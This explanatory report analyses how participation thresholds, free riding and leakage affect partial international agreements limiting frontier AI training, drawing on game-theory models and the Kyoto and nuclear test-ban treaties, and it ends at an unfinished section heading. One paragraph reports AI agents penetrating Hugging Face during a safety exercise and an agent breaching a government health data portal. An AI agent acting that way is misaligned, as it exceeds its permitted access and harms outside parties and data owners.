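# Participation Thresholds and Leakage in Partial International AI Agreements

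## What a partial AI agreement is and how it can fail

A partial international AI agreement is one in which some states limit the development of advanced AI while at least one other state, able to do the same work at a significant scale, stays outside. States bound by the agreement are its parties, and all others are non-parties. An agreement could limit many things, but the most important limit for catastrophic risk is on training frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. Compute is the obvious thing to count, and it can mean either the chips and data centres that train and run AI or the number of arithmetic operations they perform (FLOP, for floating-point operations).

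The number of countries in an agreement is a poor guide to how much computing power it covers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. An agreement among the other 191 UN members would cover about a tenth of that computing power, while a treaty between just the United States and China would cover about nine tenths. The US-China treaty would still be partial if the remaining tenth were enough for one dangerous training run.

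A partial agreement doesn't have to wait for every state to join, but its parties may give something up while the chips, money and researchers move elsewhere. Treaty drafters commonly use a participation threshold to keep parties from restraining themselves alone. This is a clause under which obligations bind nobody until a stated number, share or list of states has joined. An AI treaty might start to bind once thirty states have ratified it, once its members hold 80% of the world's AI compute, or once two named states have both joined.

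### Three ways to fail

The agreement may never take effect. A demanding threshold can leave a finished treaty waiting for years on one or two ratifications, and a single objector can stop an agreement even earlier, while states are still deciding whether to negotiate. For example, the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference instead agreed to two more years of work on a possible accord. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, though they noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty. A consensus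 rule works much like a participation threshold of 100%, though it isn't strictly one because it applies before there is any text to join.

Outsiders may also free-ride. If the parties' restraint lowers the chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, non-parties benefit without restraining themselves. They need not do anything new or hostile, only carry on as planned. This harms the agreement indirectly, because states that would have joined see that staying out is less burdensome, and existing parties start to question whether their own restraint is worthwhile.

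A separate problem is leakage, which occurs when the parties' restraint causes the restricted activity to increase among non-parties. If companies in participating countries buy fewer AI chips, the chips could become cheaper or available sooner for everyone else. A developer could move its training run to a data centre in a country outside the agreement, and researchers might follow the work. Investors might also decide that a firm outside the agreement now has a chance of winning the race.

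Restraint by the parties can also reduce activity among non-parties, which is called negative leakage. Developers behind the frontier learn from the leaders through published methods, released models and hired staff. This spread of methods and capabilities, called diffusion, decreases when the leaders stop.

The difference between free riding and leakage, which people often confuse, is whether the agreement changes what the outsider does. A non-party whose developers train exactly what they would have trained without the agreement is a free rider and contributes no leakage. If its developers train more than they had planned because the parties stopped, it contributes leakage, whether or not its government meant to exploit anyone.

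The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and some work against each other. A high threshold reassures states that fear being the only ones to hold back, but it raises the risk that the agreement never starts. The usual tool against leakage is a trade measure, meaning a ban, licence requirement or charge on trade with non-parties. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested something similar in November 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he wants access to markets to depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

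### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the increase among non-parties divided by the reduction among parties. Write ΔP for the parties' reduction and ΔN for the non-parties' increase:

$$L = \frac{\Delta N}{\Delta P}, \qquad \text{net cut} = \Delta P - \Delta N = \Delta P\,(1 - L)$$

Suppose the parties cut large-scale training by 100 units over a year, where a unit is some fixed amount of compute, and non-parties add 12 units in response. The leakage rate is 12/100, or 12%, and the world does 88 units less training than it would have without the agreement. If non-parties didn't react at all, the rate would be zero and the net cut would be the full 100 units. If non-parties trained 5 units less because they had less to copy, the rate would be −5% and the net cut would be 105 units. A rate above 100% would mean the agreement had increased total training worldwide.

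Both quantities are measured against what would have happened without the agreement. Suppose non-parties did 30 units of training last year, would have done 50 this year anyway, and actually do 62. Only 12 units of that 32-unit increase are leakage, because the other 20 would have happened even without the agreement. Nobody can observe what non-parties would have done, so every leakage rate depends on an estimate of it. Economists who study carbon leakage face the same problem.

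### When the total is the wrong measure

The leakage rate comes from climate policy, where it suits the problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. A net cut of 88 tonnes therefore has the same effect on the climate no matter who produces the remaining emissions.

Some AI harms, such as fraud and routine cyberattacks, plausibly grow in rough proportion to the total amount of capable AI in the world. The risk of catastrophe could also grow this way with total training. If each unit of large-scale training carries the same small, independent chance *p* of ending in disaster, whoever does it, the chance of at least one disaster over *E* units is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*E*, which is close to *pE* while the risk is small. With *p* at 0.01%, a net cut of 88 units removes a little under 0.9 percentage points of risk. Leakage of 12% therefore reduces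 the agreement's benefit by about 12%.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that the risk is the same "whoever does it". Suppose instead that most developers are careful enough to avoid the worst outcome, but a single reckless one is enough to cause it as soon as that developer has the capability. Then the date on which the first reckless developer gains that capability matters far more than the total, and the sensible measure of an agreement is how many months it delays that date.

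With the same 100-unit cut and 12 units of leakage, an agreement can reduce world training and still bring a catastrophe sooner. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reckless developer in a non-party needs 60 units of training compute to reach a dangerous capability. Without the agreement, it would use 4 units a month and get there in 15 months. If the agreement takes effect and all 12 leaked units go to this developer, one extra unit each month, it uses 5 units a month and gets there in 12 months. World training falls by 88 units over the year, but the catastrophe comes three months earlier.

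Changing one assumption can reverse the result. If the parties' pause stops diffusion, the outside developer has to work out for itself what it would have copied, and might need 90 units instead of 60. At 5 units a month that takes 18 months, a delay of three months. The break-even is 75 units, because the outsider's pace has risen by a quarter and its task must grow by more than that before the agreement delays it.

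Alternatively, the reckless developer closest to building dangerous AI may be in a country that joined the agreement. If that developer would have built it in 6 months and the agreement stops it, the world gains 6 months even though the outsider speeds up.

| Where the 12 leaked units go, and what else changes | First arrival without the agreement | First arrival with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
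| To the reckless outsider; nothing else changes | 15 months | 12 months | −3 months |
| To careful developers in non-parties; nothing else changes | 15 months | 15 months | 0 |
| To the reckless outsider, which now needs 90 units because it has less to copy | 15 months | 18 months | +3 months |
| To the reckless outsider, but the agreement also stops a reckless developer in a party | 6 months | 12 months | +6 months |

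Every row has a leakage rate of 12% and a net cut of 88. So neither a low nor a high leakage rate settles whether an agreement of this kind is worth having. That depends on who receives the leaked compute, how much outsiders depend on the leaders, and whether the most dangerous developer is inside the agreement.

There is some evidence on that last point, and it is a reason not to assume that the reckless developer is always foreign. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. One developer, in the country with the most compute, caused trouble outside the company and, in at least one case, across a border. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, so they don't show that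 a single developer is enough to cause one, but they do make the possibility in the last row of the table harder to dismiss.

Delay is also an imperfect measure, because six extra months have value only if someone uses them, for example to research how to keep AI systems under control or to bring more states into the agreement. Much also depends on catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the capability at which a paused leader stopped.

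### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known binding international agreement limits frontier training. Some web pages describe a ratified "Global AI Safety Treaty" or "Geneva Accords", but no official source supports either. Governments do have a few voluntary texts with very wide membership and some limited understandings between the United States and China.

One of the voluntary texts is the Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which 88 countries signed, including the United States and China. It sets out principles such as transparency and human oversight of critical decisions. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that 70 states supported the declaration on 20 February, and that the New Delhi summit ran a day over because delegates could not agree on the wording. The hosts then won over 12 reluctant countries, including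 the United States, with a clause making the guidelines voluntary and non-binding. These figures add up to 82, and the article does not account for the other six signatories. The declaration avoids all three failures only because it requires no cut from its parties, which leaves the leakage formula with a zero denominator.

The United States and China have made more progress, though none of it concerns training. After President Trump's state visit in May, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence",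 where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". Both describe the accompanying dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Even the incident channel depends on systems that the two governments may not have. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system obliging its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.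 A training limit would require far more. The June 2026 US executive order on frontier AI sets up a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days of access before a model's release and, as Tanner and colleagues note, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The United States, which has about three quarters of the compute, would therefore have to build its means of enforcing a limit almost from scratch.

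Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. According to Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The scope of the agreement is unclear. Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to major military actions, the second of which is a much narrower promise. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control and doesn't mention military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The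 understanding concerns the use of AI, so it would not limit the amount of training even if both sides fully complied.

The UN is at an earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December. Part of the difficulty is that some states suspect AI safety measures would exclude them. Renata Dwan, who worked on negotiating the UN's Global Digital Compact, says in an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some governments wondered whether AI safety would become another nuclear non-proliferation treaty, a way of keeping a powerful technology from them. She thinks agreement on the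 need to discuss safety has grown since.

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, are each recruiting partners. By Tanner and colleagues' count, 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and critical minerals, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither grouping limits training. If a partial agreement grew out of either one, the other side's leader would be the state most likely to stay out, and it could keep training AI on its own.

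The next date is the G20 leaders' summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles, an American text that ministers from every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed before the Washington summit. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles are non-binding, advise against new regulatory bodies for AI, and call on governments to weigh the drawbacks of delaying new products. This approach is nearly the opposite of limiting training. Trump and Xi will probably also hold their fourth meeting since May there, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026).

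## Why states join or stay out of a treaty

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore lasts only if its members would rather stay than leave. Economists call a treaty self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett built one of the standard models of these agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and returned to the subject in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements generally do little better than no agreement at all.

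Barrett was writing about pollution, but the model applies to any restraint that burdens the state practising it and benefits everyone.

### A stable treaty with four members out of a hundred

Take *N* identical states, each of which either restrains itself or carries on as before. Restraint costs a state *c* and gives every state in the world, itself included, a benefit *b*. If *k* states restrain themselves, the payoffs are

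$$\text{restrained state: } bk - c, \qquad \text{unrestrained state: } bk.$$

We assume that *b* is less than *c*, so a state loses by restraining itself, whatever the others do. We also assume that *c* is less than *Nb*, so every state is better off if all restrain themselves than if none do. Together, these assumptions describe a prisoners' dilemma with *N* players.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett models a treaty in three stages. Each state first decides whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to restrain themselves, based on what is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider decides separately, and none of them choose restraint. Barrett assumes that signatories keep their promises, so cheating can't explain any failure the model produces.

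Signatories will restrain themselves only if *bk* is greater than *c*. With *N* = 100, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, this requires at least four signatories.

| Number restraining themselves | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 (so they stop, and everyone gets 0) | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 99 | 95.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 96.5 | (none left) |

In a treaty with four members, each gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. No member therefore wants to leave. A fifth state would get 1.5 inside the treaty, but it already gets 4 outside, so it doesn't join. The stable treaty has four members, and the world gains 386 (4 × 0.5 plus 96 × 4) out of a possible 9,650.

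Every state would rather be one of the 96 that stay out. Barrett points out that joining is therefore a game of chicken, in which each state hopes that others will join first. A government can improve its position by convincingly ruling out signing, so a refusal to join is weak evidence about how much that government values the treaty.

The size of the stable treaty depends on the ratio of *c* to *b*. If *c* were 99.5 instead of 3.5, restraint would be worthwhile only if all 100 states joined. All 100 would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that, in general, self-enforcing treaties can hold nearly every state only when there isn't much to gain from cooperating.

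The outsiders in this model only free-ride, and leakage would make a treaty harder to sustain. If leakage offset a fifth of each member's restraint, the benefit *b* would fall from 1 to 0.8, and each of four members would get 3.2 at a cost of 3.5. The treaty would then need a fifth member to be worth having. With these numbers, the four-member treaty fails once the leakage rate passes 12.5%.

### The threat to give up

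Adding a participation threshold of 100 makes every state pivotal. If the other 99 have signed, the last one gets 96.5 by joining and nothing by refusing, because its refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. No state gains by leaving. Signing early is also safe, since a signatory has no obligations until the threshold is met.

If one state refuses anyway, the remaining 99 can give up, as the treaty requires, and get nothing, or they can write a new treaty without the holdout and get 95.5 each. They would prefer the new treaty, and the holdout expects this, so it stays out and collects 99. The same thing can happen at 98 members, at 97, and so on down. The threat to give up becomes believable only at four members, because the three left after a refusal would lose by continuing.

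Game theorists have shown that any number of players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against a cheat, if they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future. Barrett replies that this threat fails in large groups because diplomats can always renegotiate. In the best punishment he could construct, only the cheat restrains itself for one period. With 100 states, each punisher gets 1 during that period but would get 96.5 if everyone forgave the cheat and started again, so they forgive. With four states, a punisher gets 1 from punishing and only 0.5 from forgiving, so the threat holds, and the limit is again four.

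This objection is serious, but it proves less about real negotiations than it seems to. A holdout gets 99 if the others go ahead without it and 0 if they don't, while joining guarantees it 96.5, so holding out is the better choice only if it is more than 97% sure that the others will go ahead. The other 99 states can create some doubt, for example by requiring every parliament to ratify any new version of the treaty. But this is risky for them too, because if one government misjudges its chances or can't get the treaty through its own legislature, every state loses 96.5.

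Barrett himself doubts that thresholds do much to stop free riding in practice. Most treaties end up with more parties than their threshold requires, and the need to reach the threshold can't explain why the extra parties joined. He suggests that thresholds more often serve as a coordination device.

### When states choose the threshold themselves

Governments set a treaty's threshold before they decide whether to ratify it. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model this as a game in which states first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. They find that some states join and others stay out, and that the threshold keeps members from leaving. Their result also explains why states that don't intend to sign often agree to the threshold. In the example above,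 a binding threshold of 60 would give members 56.5 and outsiders 60, and both would be far better off than with the four-member treaty.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran a laboratory experiment in which players chose the participation threshold themselves. They put 72 people into twelve groups of six, and each group played 20 rounds. In every round, the group first voted on how many members a coalition would need, and the most popular number won. For 60 seconds, players could see each other's votes and change their own. They then decided whether to join, while seeing how many others had joined or refused. If enough people joined, the members paid their contributions; otherwise nobody paid.

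A contribution cost 10 and, in the simplest version, paid each of the six players 4.5. Half the groups had unequal payoffs, which made little difference. In half the groups every contribution paid out, so the best outcome was for all six players to join. In the others only the first three did, so the best outcome was a coalition of three, with the other three free riding.

| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
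|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 86 | 59 |
| Of those, rounds in which a coalition formed | 82 | 28 |
| Rounds in which any coalition formed | 102 | 57 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

A player who cared only about money would have joined a coalition of three, because each member gained 3.5 rather than nothing. But the three outsiders gained 13.5 each, and the coalition failed in 31 of the 59 rounds in which the group had voted for it. In 29 of those 31 rounds, a player whose membership was essential refused to join, and in 18 of those 29, the player who refused had voted for a threshold of three. Groups also formed 22 coalitions under a threshold of six when three contributions would have been enough, so half of what they paid was wasted. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this behavior to a dislike of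 inequality, which leads some people to give up money to stop others from riding free at their expense.

The experiment did not test whether a threat to give up is credible, because the software carried it out automatically. A group that fell one short of its threshold could not go ahead without the missing player, as 99 states could. So the high success rate with a threshold of six shows that people will join when the threshold is certain to bind. Twelve groups is also a small sample, and people playing for modest sums may resent free riders more, or less, than governments do.

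I still expect the resentment to matter for AI, since the efficient agreement probably resembles the coalition of three. A handful of states do nearly all frontier training, and it might be enough if only they stopped. Their publics would then see other countries enjoying the safety without giving anything up.

### Wide treaties and demanding ones

The discussion so far has treated restraint as all or nothing. Real treaties can require a little or a lot from each member, and the easiest way to get everyone to join is to require very little. Nearly every country belongs to the 1992 UN climate convention, and as Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), compliance with it is perfect because it doesn't oblige anyone to cut emissions. The Delhi Declaration has the same property. Full membership can therefore hide free riding, because countries can join a treaty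 that requires little of them instead of staying out of one that requires more.

A shallow treaty can still be the better choice. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues for a "broad but shallow" treaty over a "narrow but deep" one when sharing the effort among more countries lowers its total cost. Suppose there are 100 states. Total restraint is the same whether four of them restrain themselves completely or all 100 restrain themselves by 4%. If each state's cost rises with the square of its effort, because states make the easy cuts first, the total cost is 14 with four states and only 0.56 with all 100.

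Small cuts by every state suit climate change well because they add up, but the same approach could be nearly useless against the worst AI risks. If a reckless developer is 15 months from a dangerous capability, slowing everyone's training by 4% would delay that developer by less than three weeks. A complete stop by a few states could cause a much longer delay, but only if the developer is in one of those states.

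### Penalties that keep honest states out

Barrett treats participation and compliance as separate but closely related problems. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as it would have outside the treaty. So if the other members have a credible threat that deters states from leaving, the same threat also deters cheating, and the treaty needs no further measures to enforce compliance.

A state can avoid a penalty that falls only on a treaty's members by not joining. In 2001, for example, negotiators for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, agreed that a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But that country had to consent to its limit for the next period, so it could insist on a generous one or refuse to join the next round. Barrett adds that members who fear a penalty may also weaken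 the obligations so that it never applies to them. Reducing free riding in participation, compliance or depth (how much the treaty requires) tends to increase it in the other two.

Inspectors' mistakes create a further difficulty, because a penalty large enough to deter cheating may also deter honest states from joining. Barrett's model assumes that states can see what the others do, which is a reasonable approximation for a power station but a poor one for a training run. If a member of the four-member treaty cheats secretly, it saves 3.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 2.5. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of honest members, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 5.6 to deter it. But an honest member gains only 0.5 from the treaty and faces a 5% risk of the penalty,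 so it will join only if the penalty is below 10, which leaves a workable range of 5.6 to 10.

If inspectors wrongly accuse 10% of honest members instead, the penalty must be above 6.25 to deter cheats and below 5 to attract honest states, so no penalty can do both. Better inspection solves this problem. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats while still wrongly accusing 10% of honest members, any penalty between about 3.1 and 5 works. The numbers are invented, but the point applies to any AI agreement whose inspectors have to infer what a data centre is doing from its chips and electricity use.

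### Two or three large players

A hundred identical states is a bad description of frontier AI. With only two states, Barrett's model predicts that both join. If one stops restraining itself, the other would give up *c* for a smaller benefit *b* by continuing, so it stops too. This makes the threat to stop credible and keeps both in the treaty. Adding a third state can prevent full participation. With *b* = 1, two of the three sign and the third free-rides if *c* = 1.5, but all three sign if *c* = 2.5.

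The size of the participants matters as well as their number. Suppose that player A does 75% of the world's frontier training, B does 15% and C does 10%, which are roughly the shares of AI supercomputing power held by the United States, China and the rest of the world. Suppose also that each percentage point of training that stops gives every player a benefit of 1, but the player that stops it also loses 1.1.

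| Who restrains itself | Training stopped | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 7.5 | 73.5 | 90 |
| A and C | 85% | 2.5 | 85 | 74 |
| B and C | 25% | 25 | 8.5 | 14 |
| All three | 100% | 17.5 | 83.5 | 89 |

A treaty between any two players is stable, but one among all three is not, because whichever player leaves does better while the other two continue. A threshold of "two members" would therefore allow a treaty that stops 90% of training or one that stops 25%. A, the largest player, bears most of the burden of any treaty it joins and would do best if B and C restrained themselves without it. B gains almost ten times as much as A from a treaty between them, so A could reasonably ask for something in return. Barrett considers dividing the gains easier than enforcement, since there is a total gain to share.

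The two largest players could also make their restraint conditional on each other's. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that each promise to match the other's emissions cuts at a chosen rate. If one fails to match, the other can reduce its own cuts, so neither has a reason to break its promise alone. But if both are free to abandon their promises, the countries return to doing nothing.

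These examples still assume that a state loses the same amount by holding back whatever others do, which probably isn't true between rivals. A government that stops training while its rival continues may lose a military or commercial lead, but it loses much less if both stop. If this effect is strong enough, each would prefer to stop provided the other does, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which each side mostly needs to know what the other is doing. However, a rival's pause can also make it more tempting to race ahead and take a permanent lead.

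The nature of the risk could also change the players' incentives. Suppose one reckless developer anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, and every player has such a developer. If a single player stays out, the others gain nothing by continuing except perhaps some delay, so their threat to abandon the agreement is credible. This removes the main objection to a threshold of 100%, but it also removes most of the value of a partial agreement.

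This works only if the players know roughly where the danger begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same situation in climate policy, where a few large emitters might cooperate to stay below a catastrophic level of warming. It cites work by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showing that uncertainty about that level turns the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma, and that people in their experiments were then unlikely to cooperate. Climate negotiators can at least argue over a temperature, but there is no agreed estimate of how much training would produce a catastrophically dangerous AI system. A government that thinks the danger is still several training runs away has a reason to do another one.

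## Entry-into-force thresholds in the Kyoto, Paris and nuclear test-ban treaties

In the simple model, a threshold of 100% makes every state decisive, because a state that refuses to join expects the others to stop restraining themselves. Real thresholds have had very different results. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took seven years to come into force, the Paris Agreement took less than eleven months, and the treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force after thirty years.

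### How Russia got a veto over Kyoto

Under Article 25, as reproduced in the United Nations treaty record, the Kyoto Protocol would take effect on the ninetieth day after two conditions were met. At least 55 states had to ratify it, and they had to include enough industrialised states, meaning those listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention, to account for at least 55% of Annex I's total carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Ratifications by China, India and other developing countries counted towards the first condition, but their emissions didn't count towards the second, and they had no emissions targets.

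The Kyoto Protocol's condition on the number of states had almost no effect. It was met in May 2002, when Iceland became the 55th state to ratify. Of those 55 states, only the Czech Republic, Romania and Iceland counted towards the emissions condition, and together they accounted for 2.5% of the total.

The bargaining was over emissions, and a table in the climate convention's (UNFCCC) *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its Third Session* fixed each state's share in advance. The United States had 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.4% and Australia 2.1%. A state needed more than 45% to block the protocol alone, so no state had a veto when the talks ended in December 1997. In March 2001, the Bush administration announced that it would not ratify.

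| States already out | Share still available | Margin above 55% | States able to block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45 points | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan, Germany |

Without the United States, any state with more than 8.9% of the emissions could stop the protocol from taking effect. Only Russia had that much, and Japan fell short by about a third of a percentage point. Australia didn't ratify until December 2007, which reduced the margin enough to give Japan and Germany a veto as well. Both ratified within days of each other in mid-2002. By the autumn of 2004, the ratifying states had 44.4% of the emissions. Without the United States and Russia, they could not reach 55% even if every other state joined. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, which raised the total to 61.8%, and the protocol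 took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

Russia already had a generous deal. Its target was to emit no more than in 1990, and its emissions had since fallen with the collapse of the Soviet economy. Choose Climate, a website on climate negotiations, puts Russian emissions at 14.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head in 1990 and 10.44 tonnes in 1995, while the target would have allowed 15.5 tonnes in 2012. Russia could sell the unused allowances to countries that were over their limits. The American refusal gave Moscow a veto, but it also removed what would probably have been the biggest buyer.

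At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, governments also raised the credit Russia could claim for managing its forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 5% of its 1990 emissions. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this had helped and that he would speed up ratification. It's hard to know how much either concession mattered, since Russia might have ratified anyway for the allowances. But the forest credit, which was part of what the other parties gave Russia in return for participating, did weaken the protocol's limits.

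The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force without the United States, the largest emitter, only because its drafters had set a low enough threshold, 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. When it took effect, countries responsible for 38% of those emissions were still outside it. A 65% threshold would have allowed the United States to block it alone.

### Forty-four vetoes over the test ban

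The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions. According to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, Article XIV delays entry into force until 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified. These are the countries that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the Canadian foreign ministry's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Any one of them, whether North Korea or the United States, can therefore block entry into force by not ratifying, however many other states ratify.

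Thirty-five of the 44 states that must ratify the nuclear test-ban treaty before it can enter into force have done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia ratified but later withdrew its ratification. The treaty is still not in force, although more than nine in ten of the world's states have ratified it, including Tonga, which became the 179th in July 2026.

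Other governments could meet Russia's demands for ratifying Kyoto, but the demands of the states holding out on the test ban may be impossible to meet. In the 1996 negotiations India wanted the preamble to refer to the elimination of nuclear weapons within a "time-bound framework". The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* describes how France, Britain and the United States rejected even a statement that the treaty aimed to curb the development of nuclear weapons. Satisfying India would not have been enough, because the treaty needs all nine states, and several of them are rivals with a reason to wait for one another to ratify.

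Russia, for example, withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with effect from 3 November 2023. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a backgrounder from November 2026, explains the withdrawal as a way of matching the status of the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. In a letter dated 2 November 2023, reproduced in the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), Russia's foreign minister confirmed that the country was still a signatory and would keep taking part in the treaty's preparatory commission.

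Russia's reversal of its ratification changed little legally beyond raising the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. JIIA (2023), a Japanese research institute, points out that this was not a withdrawal, because the treaty was not in force. Until a treaty enters into force, a state can reverse its ratification with a letter. If the test-ban treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and cite "extraordinary events" that put its supreme interests at risk.

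### What the test ban achieved without entering into force

Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that more than 90% of the treaty's planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are ready. The network detects shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Its designers wanted it to detect any explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more, and it can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Thirty-two of the sites are in Russia, which finished the last one in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends the data to Vienna. Floyd's *Less testing was a choice* reports that the network has recorded every test that North Korea has declared.

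Testing has almost stopped too. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. India and Pakistan carried out the later tests in 1998, and North Korea did so from 2006 to 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). None of the three has signed the treaty.

This doesn't show that signing stops a state from testing, because a government that plans to test has a good reason not to sign. Much of the restraint also began before the treaty, with the last Soviet test in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. The treaty may still have helped these pauses last. In 2016, for instance, the five permanent members of the Security Council pledged not to "defeat the object or purpose" of the treaty (Tri-Valley CAREs, *Advancing the CTBT and Defending the De Facto Nuclear Test Moratorium*, 2023).

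The testing pauses may also explain why the 100% threshold hasn't worked as the simple model predicts. The other states have continued to refrain from testing, so the nine get most of the benefit without ratifying. The nine also keep the right to test again, which some of them evidently value.

That right has become more important recently. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and promised a proportionate response if another state began testing.

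These accusations are hard to settle because the treaty isn't in force. The network can't detect very small explosions, and Floyd told Chernenko that it never will. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site, but until it takes effect they can only practise. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes about 250 experts investigating an imaginary test in Namibia in November, with 150 tonnes of equipment. It was their third full field exercise in thirty years. Money is also a problem, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that some countries are behind on their contributions.

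An AI agreement could follow the test-ban treaty in building its inspectorate before entry into force, but it probably couldn't copy the treaty's monitoring network. Seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion without the cooperation of the state responsible, whereas a training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites can find a large data centre and perhaps estimate its electricity use, but they can't show what it is computing, so an AI agreement would need access to sites much earlier than the test ban did.

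### Why Paris was quick

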